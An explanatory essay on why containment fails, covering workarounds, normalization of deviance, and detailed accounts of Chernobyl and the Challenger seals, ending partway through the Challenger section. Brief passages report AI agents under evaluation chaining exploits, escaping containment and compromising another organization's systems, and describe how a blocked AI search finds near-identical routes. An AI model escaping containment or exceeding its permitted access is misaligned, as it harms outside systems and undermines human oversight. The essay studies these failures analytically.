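# Workarounds, normalization of deviance and the defeat of containment

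## How could a system with no goals get past its containment?

Containment, in the broad sense, is any physical, technical or procedural barrier meant to keep a hazard within set limits. Examples include the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, the relief valve on a boiler, and a hospital rule that two nurses must check a dose before anyone gives it. One common kind of barrier is the interlock, a device that stops a machine from running while a dangerous condition holds, such as the one that turns off a microwave oven when someone opens its door.

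Many of the hazards behind such barriers come from goalless systems, which represent no aim and do not search for ways to reach one. A water pump turns while current flows through its motor. A reactor core heats up or cools down according to the state of its fuel, coolant and control rods. A simple classifier, such as a spam filter, scores an email and stops. All of these can fail, and a reactor can fail terribly, but none of them looks for a way out. Hazards from goalless systems still get past their containment, although one might expect the failures to stay roughly where they start. One explanation is that operators, managers and whole organizations look for ways around a barrier when it keeps them from finishing their work.

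### Systems that search for another route

The psychologist William James described the difference between searching and not searching in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it forever, although a short detour round its edge would bring them to the magnet. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar in the same way. A live frog in the bubbles' position also swims straight up and hits the glass, but then it explores until it finds the rim. James calls this "the fixed end, the varying means". The filings follow a fixed path, and whether it takes them to the magnet depends on accident.

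*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar contrast into a test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the odds are swapped so that the cheese is probably on the left, a mouse that learns of the swap starts going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't adapt when someone fits a wider pipe, so it is not an agent, even though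 it blocked the old one.

It is hard to contain a searching system by blocking its routes one at a time. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, a search that is blocked from one option tends to find a similar option that satisfies the same criterion, and in a rich enough world nobody can list all the similar options in advance. The problem goes away in tic-tac-toe, where all the options can be listed. But if a machine that maximizes human happiness is forbidden to hand out heroin, it will very likely find another drug or trick with much the same effect. The article adds that people treat laws this way too. When a profitable practice is outlawed, a similar one often appears that just stays within the letter of the law. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of an actual escape. According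 to the report, in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation chained several exploits together, escaped containment and compromised another organization's production systems.

The line between the frog and the filings is not sharp. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats agency as a spectrum but excludes thermostats, because a thermostat cannot adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. On that view, calling a system goal-directed means only that a certain formal model fits it. This matters little for a pump or a spam filter, but it matters more for a language model, because people disagree about which formal model fits.

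Kenton and colleagues argue that whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If a heater is rewired so that it cools the room, the thermostat will go on switching it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew of the rewiring would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. By the same reasoning, a reactor on its own searches for nothing, but a system that includes its crew, its managers and the ministry that wants the electricity does a lot of searching. That is true by definition, but it takes evidence to show whether the people search for ways past the barriers.

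### Why a failure might stay local, and why it might not

This section tests the inference that failures in a system with no goals will stop at the first barrier strong enough to withstand their force. The reasoning is that a hazard needs either enough force to break a sound barrier or a route around it, and a system with no goals does not look for routes.

Some proposals for safer AI rest on similar reasoning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would build theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities attached, without pursuing any goals in the world. They call it safe by design because, they argue, the gravest dangers, such as an AI that deceives people to preserve itself, come from agency. Their claim is narrower than the inference above, since it concerns loss of control rather than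 every sort of failure. They also concede that someone could supply a goal and turn the non-agentic system into the planning half of an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result.

The inference also has a gap unrelated to people, because some failures generate their own force. A self-limiting failure stops once its immediate cause runs out. If a water tank splits, for example, the flooding stops when the tank is empty. A self-propagating failure creates the conditions that keep it going, as when a fire heats the wood next to it until that burns too.

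In the simplest model, whether failures die out or keep spreading depends on *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *k* is below 1, a single failure leads on average to 1/(1 − *k*) failures, counting itself, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1 and nothing intervenes, the expected total grows without limit. At *k* = 1.1, the fiftieth round of failures is on average more than a hundred times the size of the first. Much containment works by lowering *k*, as a firebreak does, and a system whose *k* stays above 1 can do enormous damage without having any goals.

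Barriers can also fail together. Suppose that each of three barriers fails once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, all three fail at once on one demand in a million. But if the three share a power supply that fails once in a thousand demands and disables them all, the combined risk is about one in a thousand. Engineers call the loss of several barriers at once through one shared cause a common-cause failure. The cause may be a faulty cable, a flood, or a person who wants all three barriers disabled.

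The best-known account of large accidents with no agent behind them is *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow began work on after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that in a plant with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that no designer expected, and cascade. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, in sequences that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly alters the others. Perrow's book opens with a domestic example, which Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* also uses, in which a mishap with a coffee pot, keys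 locked indoors, a neighbour's car that can't be used and a bus strike together leave someone stranded. Each failure is trivial and had a backup, and none of them alone is the cause. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the system's structure makes them inevitable, however rare they are. His remedy was to build systems in modules, so that a failure in one cannot spread to the next. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply the theory to AI, where one model's errors can become the next model's input; a screen that asks the user to confirm an action would loosen the coupling. They also describe Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow had already put Chernobyl down to management failures in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), where he kept the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very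 hard to play safe.

### Slips, workarounds, bypasses and normalization

People open barriers in different ways that are easy to confuse. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found that only 17 defined "workaround". Some authors treat workarounds as a subset of errors or violations, and others as innovations. The differences matter a great deal to the question of who defeats containment.

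A slip is an unintended action, such as reaching for the hall light and switching off the freezer instead. No barrier was keeping the person from what they wanted, and they would undo the mistake at once if they noticed it.

A workaround is an informal way of getting the job done when a rule, device or barrier stands in the way. Office staff carrying boxes through a self-closing fire door prop it open with a chair. They do this deliberately, but their goal is to move the boxes. Workarounds need not be careless. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems* describes many as improvised repairs to badly designed or impracticable work processes. Some are ingenious. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* mentions physicians who deliberately order the wrong drug so that the alert system will suggest the right one. Like James's frog, people using workarounds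 keep the same goal while changing how they reach it.

To bypass a safeguard is to switch it off or defeat it, with or without authorization. The chair in the fire door is an unauthorized bypass. An authorized bypass is approved by someone with the authority to do so, such as a building manager who turns off the smoke alarm on one floor for an afternoon while a contractor sands the boards. The bypass is recorded, but someone still has to remember to turn the alarm back on. Similar permissions can become routine. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, which allowed it to fly although engineers had not completely resolved potential problems.

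The acts above can all contribute to normalization of deviance, the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in a study of the loss of the shuttle Challenger. Suppose a few drivers at a delivery depot roll through the stop sign at the gate on quiet mornings, and nobody gets hurt. A year later all the drivers do it at all hours, new drivers learn it from old ones, and people hoot at anyone who stops. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017), which also uses a driving example, points out that drivers trust their past practice when they should be assessing the risk. As Barkett and colleagues stress, this can happen without anyone meaning harm. The people involved sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe, unlike the "amoral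 calculator" of older theories, who weighs up a violation and decides that it is worthwhile.

In the ASA Culture Section interview *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), Vaughan described a belief in acceptable risk that forms at the small scale, while a "culture of production" at the large scale pushes it forward. Production pressure is the steady demand for output, speed or low cost that competes with safety. Under this pressure, practice often drifts, meaning that what people do moves gradually away from the designed or written procedure. Drift and normalization usually go together, but people can also drift while knowing that they are cutting a corner. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, often occur between drift and disaster. If a van at the depot gate brakes just short of a cyclist, the managers can take it as a warning or as evidence that the brakes work.

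### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that people do the searching that the system does not can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weaker version does not establish a stronger one.

On the strong version of this argument, containment fails mainly because of people. The machine creates the hazard, but people under production pressure open a way past the barriers, most of which would have held if left alone.

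In the moderate version, people are one cause among several. This is close to the usual view in systems safety, the engineering discipline that studies accidents as products of whole systems. In that view, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) summarizes it, accidents arise from a combination of contributing factors. A workaround causes damage when it combines with a flaw in the equipment or a gap in someone's training, and without that flaw or gap the same workaround would have been harmless.

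On the weak version, people matter much less than design. A well-designed system survives ordinary human behaviour, while a badly designed one can fail even when everybody follows the rules. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. They conclude that removing hazards and simplifying and decoupling systems protects better than adding protective devices. They would probably not accept the weak version as it stands, though, because they also describe pressure on employees to bend safety rules to meet deadlines.

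The same accident can support more than one version. Perrow read Three Mile Island as a product of complexity and tight coupling. Barkett and colleagues accept that reading and add that years of improvised workarounds had become standard practice before the relief valve stuck open. One way to tell the versions apart is to ask what would have happened if everyone had left the barriers as designed. The case supports the strong version if those barriers would have prevented the accident and people had removed them to get their work done, and the weak version if the hazard would have got through anyway. Many cases will fall in between, where people had weakened a barrier that might have failed regardless.

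## Did the Chernobyl operators defeat the reactor's safety systems?

Early on 26 April 1986, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of one of its safety features. Soviet scientists presented the first official account at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that August. They said the crew had broken the rules, switched off the reactor's protection and lost control, which made the accident look like a clear case of people defeating containment. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) largely accepted this account in a report known as INSAG-1. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, the group withdrew much of what it had written about the operators.

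### The 1986 account and its revision

The Soviet delegation attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations" by the unit's staff. INSAG found this plausible and did not try to construct other explanations. It wrote that the crew had disabled three parts of the reactor's protection. One was a trip, an automatic signal that shuts the reactor down, which INSAG believed would have saved the reactor. INSAG also wrote, based on what Soviet experts said in the week after the meeting, that normal procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts (MW) of heat, but no such rule existed.

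INSAG-1 did not blame the crew alone. Its first lesson was that designers should make nuclear plants as invulnerable as possible to operator error, and even to deliberate violations. In its work on the accident, INSAG also coined the term "safety culture" for the safety regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant. It later widened the term to cover managers, designers, regulators and the underlying law.

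Much of the new evidence came from the Soviet Union. In 1991 a commission under N. A. Shteynberg, working for the state body that supervised nuclear safety, compared the reactor's design with the Soviet safety regulations that had applied to it and found that it violated nine articles. The commission also cited psychologists who had compared Chernobyl's staff with those of other Soviet plants and found them typical. It concluded that the crew's mistakes had initiated the accident and that the design had made the consequences disproportionately disastrous. The IAEA published the commission's report together with INSAG's revision, which also shifted blame toward the design but left more of it with the crew than the commission had.

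### A safety test that waited for the grid

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet type of reactor in which water boils in about 1,660 vertical tubes that run through a stack of graphite 7 metres high. The steam drove two turbines. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps giving off heat, so pumps must keep moving water through the reactor. If the station lost its outside power supply, the emergency diesel generators would need some time to start. The designers proposed powering the pumps during that time with a turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops and can still generate electricity.

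The station should have run this test before Unit 4 entered service, but the unit started up in December 1983 without it. According to a later overview of the accident in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the voltage had fallen too quickly in earlier attempts at the station, and the 1986 test was meant to try out new voltage regulators.

The crew planned to run the test at the end of a scheduled shutdown for maintenance. They began reducing power at about 01:00 on 25 April, and by the afternoon the reactor was at half power. At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the station to keep generating because another power plant was late in starting up, according to an account in Nuclear Engineering International by Anatoly Dyatlov. Dyatlov was the deputy chief engineer, had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room on the night of the test. The controller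 let Unit 4 resume the shutdown at about 23:00, so the night shift ran the test.

This is the most direct sign of production pressure on the test. There is less evidence that the crew rushed it. Dyatlov expected the remaining work to take about half an hour and remembered a quiet control room. But the test was to end with the reactor shut down, so if the crew had abandoned it, they would presumably have had to wait for the next shutdown to try again. The Shteynberg commission blamed some of the night's violations on a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal no matter what. It also said that the system of rewards and penalties at most Soviet nuclear plants encouraged staff to put planned output ahead of safety.

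### The protections that the crew disabled

Operators at Chernobyl could easily bypass some safety systems by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures allowed this in some circumstances. The table shows what INSAG and the commission concluded in the IAEA volume about the protections at issue. The steam drums are the large horizontal tanks in which steam separates from water.

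| Protection | Purpose | What the crew did | Did the rules allow it? | Did it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling system | Feed water to the core after a major pipe break | Isolated it at 14:00 on 25 April and left it off | Yes, with the Chief Engineer's approval, which they had; the commission still counted complete disconnection as a violation | No; no signal called for it before the explosion |
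| Two-turbine trip | Shut the reactor down when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 on 26 April | Yes; at such low power the procedures required it | Probably not for the worse; it might have set off the explosion about 36 seconds earlier |
| Steam drum water level trip | Shut the reactor down if the water falls too low | Left the threshold at −1,100 mm when it should have been −600 mm | No, though INSAG considered even full disabling allowable | No; protection at the lower level kept working |
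| Steam drum pressure trip | Stop the turbine, not the reactor, if steam pressure falls | Lowered the threshold from 55 to 50 kg/cm² at 00:36 | Yes | No |

INSAG had thought that the two-turbine trip would have saved the reactor if the crew had not blocked it. By 1992 it had learned that shutting this reactor down was itself dangerous, so an earlier trip would probably have destroyed it earlier. Accounts differ on why the crew blocked the trip. The commission linked the bypass to measurements of the turbine's vibration, while Dyatlov linked it to falling steam pressure. According to the later overview in Nuclear Engineering International, the crew blocked the trip so that they could repeat the test if necessary. Only the last explanation closely resembles a workaround under pressure to get a result.

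The test programme authorized the operators to isolate the emergency cooling system, but the bypass lasted longer than planned because the grid controller unexpectedly asked the station to keep supplying electricity. The system stayed off for more than eleven hours, most of them at half power. INSAG saw this as a sign of poor safety culture, and thought that both the crew and the people who wrote the procedures took disabling protection rather lightly. That criticism seems fair even though the bypass did not change the outcome. Dyatlov pointed out that the explosion destroyed the cooling system and left no intact core for it to cool.

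The crew did not disable the most important trips, which protected the reactor against excessive power and against power that rose too fast. The commission found that both stayed on throughout. Their signals came three seconds after an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button.

### Steam that raised the power

A nuclear chain reaction follows the same arithmetic as spreading failures, but here *k* is the number of further fissions that each fission causes. At steady power *k* is exactly 1. Engineers call the departure from 1 reactivity, and adding reactivity raises *k*. Most of the neutrons that sustain the reaction appear at once, but in this reactor roughly half a percent appeared after a delay, typically of seconds. As long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than this delayed share, power rises slowly enough for people and machines to control it. Above that level, power can multiply in a fraction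 of a second.

In an RBMK, the graphite slows neutrons so that they cause more fissions, while the water carries heat away and absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons and reactivity rises. Engineers call this property a positive void coefficient, where a void is a steam bubble in the coolant. It means that a rise in power makes more steam, which raises the power further.

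The designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would first rise by twice the delayed neutron fraction and then fall until the reactor shut itself down. Other calculations, the earliest from 1980, gave a rise of about five times that fraction and a runaway reaction instead of a shutdown. At high power, the heating of the fuel offset the effect of steam on reactivity, but it could fail to do so at low power, where the same increase in heat produced a much larger volume of steam. The commission found no calculations or experiments on this below half power.

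The void coefficient was high partly for economic reasons. A fresh core contained about 240 extra absorbers, which kept the coefficient down. As the fuel burned, the station removed them to get more energy out of each load, and by April 1986 Unit 4 had one left.

### How the crew put the reactor in danger

At 00:28, with the reactor producing about 500 MW of heat, the crew switched from one automatic control system to another and the power fell to about 30 MW. INSAG called this an operator error in 1986, but by 1992 it was no longer sure, because Dyatlov had told it that the control system was not working properly.

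A reactor's power is hard to raise again soon after it has fallen, because xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up for some hours after the drop. To overcome this, the crew pulled control rods out of the core. By about 01:00 they had the reactor steady at 200 MW, well short of the 700 MW in the test programme, and they went ahead with the test at that power.

INSAG says the operators couldn't reach 700 MW and changed the test on the spot to fit the reactor's condition. Dyatlov denied this in a second article in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that he had chosen 700 MW himself because an earlier version of the plan included a check of the safety valves, which needed a lot of steam. The rundown test did not, so he decided that 200 MW was enough. Operating rules did not forbid that level. But on either account, the crew changed the test conditions without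 analysing what the change would do, and nobody had properly studied how the reactor behaved at low power. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, although it had no calculations to prove this.

Pulling out the rods also took the reactor below a limit that did appear in the rules. The limit applied to the operating reactivity margin, which is the absorbing capacity of the control rods still inside the core, expressed as a number of standard rods. The crew needed the Chief Engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods and had to shut down immediately at 15. Calculations made after the accident, from data the plant computer had stored on tape, put the margin at about eight rods just before the test.

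The crew therefore violated an important rule, but INSAG thought they probably did not know the margin's value. According to the IAEA report, the equipment that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value. It also became unreliable during the test. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low, and no trip depended on it. The operating procedures presented the limit as a way to keep power evenly distributed across the core, so even an operator who took it seriously had no reason to think the emergency shutdown depended on it.

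### The shutdown button

Each main control rod had a neutron absorber with 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below it. When the operators raised the absorber, the graphite kept water out of the channel, which made the rod more effective in normal use. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. If the rod then started down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the bottom of the core became more reactive. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so this lasted about three seconds, and full insertion took about 18 seconds.

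With plenty of rods partly inserted, their absorbers took effect quickly and outweighed the graphite. Post-accident calculations that the commission cited show how much depended on the margin:

- At about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown strongly reduced reactivity.
- At 15 rods, it removed less than the delayed share in the first six seconds.
- At seven rods, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

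The core was so large that its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors that night, with xenon concentrated between them. Power could therefore rise uncontrollably in the lower half while absorbers were entering the upper half.

At 01:23:04 the crew cut off steam to the turbine and the test began. Over the next 36 seconds the flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15 per cent as four of the eight pumps slowed. The commission found no rise in power during that time. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later the overpower alarms came on, and by 01:23:49 instruments were registering high pressure in the space around the core, a sign that fuel channels had burst.

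The commission could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov said that the work was finished and the foreman calmly ordered the shutdown. By his account, the operators used a safety device exactly as they should have, and it destroyed the reactor. INSAG, more cautiously, thought that extra steam from the slowing flow had probably added some reactivity and that the rods had probably also made a decisive contribution. Three independent Soviet computer models support the basic mechanism, since all of them show reactivity rising as the rods go in. However, the power surge in these models ranges from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level, and none of them reproduces the alarms at three seconds.

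Nobody bypassed the last barrier, the sealed space around the core, which could hold the steam from two fuel channels bursting at once. More channels than that burst, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate above the core. The moving plate tore the remaining channels and jammed the control rods about halfway in. The reactor lost its cooling, its shutdown system and its confinement almost together, in a common-cause failure that by then required no further human action. RBMKs had no outer containment shell, and the commission thought there was too little research to tell whether one would have greatly reduced the consequences.

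### A fault that the designers already knew about

Engineers had seen the rod effect in late 1983, during the start-up of Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and of Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The teams in charge proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many of them operators could withdraw completely. The chief design organization told all the RBMK stations that it intended to impose such a limit. It never did, and the new rods did not arrive before the accident. INSAG wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur seems to have been widespread.

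An even earlier warning followed a 1975 accident at the Leningrad station, when a commission recommended a lower void coefficient, different control rods and a faster emergency shutdown, according to Dyatlov in Nuclear Engineering International. Chernobyl's operating staff did not learn what had caused the Leningrad accident.

The commission also found production pressure in the design of the shutdown system. RBMKs supplied a large part of the electricity on their grids, and the designers did not want every emergency signal to shut a reactor down completely, so they built a system that would normally reduce power in a controlled way to a level at which the station could keep running. An early draft had 68 emergency rods, and its absorbers covered the full height of the core. The final design for the first RBMKs had 21 emergency rods, and most absorbers were only 5 metres long. In the commission's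 view, the designers had judged the emergency system by how efficiently the plant would serve the grid rather than by nuclear safety, which was the system's proper function.

The reactor's design departed from written safety standards for years while reactors of that type kept running. This has something in common with normalization of deviance, for which there is much fuller evidence from NASA's shuttle programme. One difference is that the reactor's designers never listed the departures as violations, so nobody had to decide formally whether to accept them.

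### Dyatlov's defence and INSAG's answer

Dyatlov had a personal stake in the argument, having received a very high dose of radiation that night and spent almost four years in prison for his part in the accident. In his first article for Nuclear Engineering International, he called the design "the sole reason" for the disaster. He argued that the crew had followed the documents they had, that the instruments gave no warning before the button was pressed, and that controlling the reactor at low power could require up to 1,000 manipulations an hour. He admitted that the crew had made one mistake, which was to overlook the fall in the reactivity margin.

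Dyatlov later tried to show that this mistake had little effect. Using another researcher's estimate that a change of 25 rods in the margin alters the void effect by 0.5 percentage points, he calculated that the missing seven rods had added 0.14 points to an effect that already stood at 2.5 to 3.0. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the effect of steam on reactivity. The margin also determined how the shutdown rods would affect the reactor, and the difference between 15 rods and seven or eight was very large in that respect. Dyatlov replied that properly designed rods have no dangerous positions.

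INSAG did not accept this. It wrote that the crew had raised the control rods so far that even faultless ones would have had to travel some distance before absorbing many neutrons, and that any responsible operator should know to avoid this. It also rejected the argument that running at 200 MW was acceptable because nothing forbade it. In its view, when the reactor would not behave as planned, the crew should have stopped the test and had someone evaluate the change. INSAG still considered the crew's critical actions "most ill judged", and some of its harshest criticism was of the changes they made on the spot.

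INSAG is right that the crew should have stopped, but by then stopping may not have been safe. The commission believed that from about 00:30 any use of the emergency shutdown would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If the crew had abandoned the test and pressed the shutdown button, the result would probably have been the same. The commission also described how the reactor could reach a similar state without any operator intervention. An automatic power reduction from full power, starting with a permitted margin of 26 rods, could leave it at 200 to 300 MW with fewer than 15 rods an hour later. The rules then required an immediate shutdown, which could have caused an explosion.

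### The repairs

Most of the later changes were to the machine. Soviet officials told INSAG that engineers had installed 80 to 90 extra absorbers in each reactor and had begun using more highly enriched fuel to compensate. These changes cut the void effect from about five times the delayed neutron share to roughly equal to it. New control rods left no column of water at the bottom and could be fully inserted within 12 seconds instead of 18. A separate set of 24 fast rods could shut the reactor down in less than 2.5 seconds. The operating rules now set a minimum power of 700 MW for steady running and a minimum margin of 30 rods, and engineers added a display of the margin to the control room.

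A new operating limit prohibited bypassing the emergency protection while the reactor was at power, and any bypass now required two keys, presumably so that no one person could do it alone. This is a sensible precaution, but a second key would probably have made little difference in 1986. The Chief Engineer had approved isolating the emergency cooling, and the procedures called for blocking the two-turbine trip, so a second keyholder would have had good reason to agree.

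Chernobyl gives little support to the strong version of the claim, in which people defeat barriers that would otherwise have held. If the crew had left every automatic protection in place, the reactor would probably still have exploded, perhaps half a minute sooner. Taken alone, the bypasses fit the weak version, in which the design is mostly responsible. Withdrawing the control rods mattered more. The crew did this to compensate for the xenon, and in doing so crossed a limit they could hardly see. With a margin well above 15 rods, the shutdown would very likely have worked. The crew's actions and the design faults were dangerous in combination, which fits the moderate version, though the design mattered more than INSAG judged in 1986.

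## How did NASA come to launch shuttles with faults it knew about?

Unlike the designers of the Chernobyl reactor, NASA formally accepted faults in the space shuttle many times, in reviews and signed documents. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch because hot gas had leaked through a seal in one of its booster rockets. On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Each accident killed seven astronauts. Engineers had known for years that the seals sometimes burned and that foam came off the tank.

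To investigate the first loss, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The commission's 1986 report reproduces memos, test results and testimony about the seals going back to the 1970s, so readers can follow NASA's acceptance of the fault almost flight by flight.

### A joint that opened under pressure

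Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol made their motors under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each motor was a stack of steel segments. At the field joints, which crews put together at the launch site, the rim of one segment slotted into a groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran round the joint to keep the burning gas in, and putty in front of them shielded them from the heat. When the motor lit, the pressure was meant to push the putty towards the O-rings and compress the air in between, which would press the primary O-ring into the gap. The secondary O-ring was a backup.

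NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly on cost. Its selection board ranked the company last of four for design and development, but decided that Thiokol could correct the weaknesses and still be much cheaper than its rivals. The design borrowed from the Air Force's reliable Titan III rocket, in which tightly fitting insulation held back most of the gas. But the shuttle's O-rings had to take the full pressure with only putty in front of them.

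In a 1977 test, engineers filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly, but the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches. This "joint rotation" could leave the secondary O-ring out of contact with the surface it was meant to seal. Engineers at Marshall objected strongly. In January 1979 one of them, Leon Ray, wrote a memo for a superior to sign that called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to it. Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered much, and NASA kept the basic design, with larger O-rings and thicker shims.

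### How erosion became acceptable

Neither organization expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, but it did on the second flight. The table gives some of the main steps after that. "Blow-by" means hot gas or soot got past an O-ring. The nozzle joint is a similar joint lower down the motor.

| Flight | Joint temperature | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | Erosion 0.053 inches deep on a primary O-ring, the worst in any field joint before Challenger | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
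| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and kept flying |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Blow-by in two field joints; heat damage to a secondary O-ring | Noted that cold made blow-by more likely, and accepted the risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | A primary O-ring in a nozzle joint that had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |
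| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Blow-by in two field joints | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |

The case for flying after 41-B was based on a calculation and a laboratory test. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and the test showed that an O-ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 per cent. Later tests showed that an O-ring could still seal with as much as 0.125 inches missing, more than twice the worst erosion in any field joint.

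The calculation assumed that the O-ring had already sealed when the jet hit it, but on 51-B it had not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that technicians had checked that nozzle joint for leaks at too low a pressure, so putty had probably hidden a faulty O-ring. They would use a higher pressure from then on. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it should be suspect for the field joint too. Mulloy answered that technicians already checked the field joints at the higher pressure. That check could find O-rings that were faulty from the start, but a sound O-ring could also fail to seal, for instance if it was too cold.

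The leak check was damaging the seals. Technicians pumped air between the two O-rings, and by early 1984 they had raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure revealed bad O-rings, but it also blew holes in the putty, and at ignition each hole could direct a jet of hot gas at the primary O-ring. Field joints had shown damage on one of the first nine flights. The Commission's table lists damage on six of the next 15, although its text puts the share at over half. Thiokol and NASA both understood that the check could lead to this damage and accepted the risk so that the check would be reliable.

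NASA ranked parts by what would happen if they failed, and in 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup. In the same entry, engineers admitted that nobody knew whether the secondary O-ring would work above 40 per cent of maximum pressure. In December 1982, Marshall moved the joint to category 1, for parts without a backup. NASA required such systems to survive a failure, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two managers indicated that the purpose of the waiver was to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this. Many managers still believed that the secondary O-ring would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly.

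Mulloy imposed the launch constraint after 51-B and waived it for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the erosion problem in Marshall's tracking system, although it was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had requested the closure, told the Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the proposal, but that the staff who ran the system mistakenly recorded the problem as closed.

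Some people were trying hard to fix the joint. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote of an "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. In August Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they hurried to find a fix. Thiokol set up a task force and listed 43 possible designs for the field joint alone. But the task force got little support from the rest of the company, and Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began one October report with "HELP!"

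### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might drop to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They had tested how fast a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the test ended. A slow primary O-ring was dangerous because its backup, the secondary O-ring, could be relied on only briefly after ignition. Thiokol expected the secondary to seal during the first 0.17 seconds, but gave it only a slight chance after 0.33 seconds.

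At 8:45 that evening, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida began a teleconference. Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had ever been on a flight. Boisjoly described the soot from that flight as black as coal. Somebody pointed out that flight 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, but he could not.

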